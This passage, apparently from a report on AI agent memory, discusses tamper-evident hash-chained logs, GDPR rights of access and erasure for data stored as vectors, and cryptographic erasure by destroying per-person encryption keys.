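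Logging suits fast weights and other stores that change too often to decode. For the log to count as evidence, nobody should be able to change it unnoticed. A standard way is to chain the entries, so that the fingerprint of entry $r_n$ also depends on the one before it:

$$h_n=H(h_{n-1}\,\|\,r_n)$$

$H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins the two items. Altering an early entry changes every later fingerprint, so an auditor who kept only the latest one would notice. An operator can still leave an input out of the log from the start, and only a replay might reveal the omission. The log may also be hard to use, since a readable record of every input can run to millions of lines.

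### Access to vectors and their erasure

Privacy law already comes close to requiring that memory about identifiable people be readable. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information that relates to an identifiable person. Storing that information as a vector instead of text doesn't by itself take it outside the law, especially when the service files the vector under a user's account. Even a vector without such a link may identify someone, since attackers have recovered most of the full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Whether a vector counts as personal data can differ between companies, depending on who could realistically link it to a person.

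People have a right to a copy of their personal data, and the company that holds it must communicate with them in an intelligible form and plain language. A file of 4,096 numbers would hardly meet that standard. A company that stores text beside the vectors can send the text, but one that keeps only vectors would have to decode them and might send people false statements about themselves. The right to a copy also covers inferences, such as an agent's conclusion that a user is short of money. The separate right to take data to another provider covers only data the person provided, so it doesn't guarantee the portability that Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues want.

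People can also have their data erased in many circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent for its use, with exceptions for legal claims and some other cases. If the memory record is text, the operator deletes the note, rebuilds the index to remove its embedding, clears cached states, and finds any summaries that drew on the note. An operator who keeps recurrent state or fast weights must also discard them or rebuild them from a log that omits the note.

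The log then holds the same personal data, and deleting an entry would break the chain of fingerprints. Cryptographic erasure, which is in the scope of the W3C AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group, can erase the data without breaking the chain. The operator encrypts each person's entries under a separate key and computes the chain from the encrypted text. To erase the entries, it destroys the key. The chain can still be verified, but nobody can read or replay the entries. Regulators might not accept this as complete erasure in every case. Destroying the key also doesn't remove vectors that the service has already decrypted into a live search index, so the index has to be rebuilt as well.
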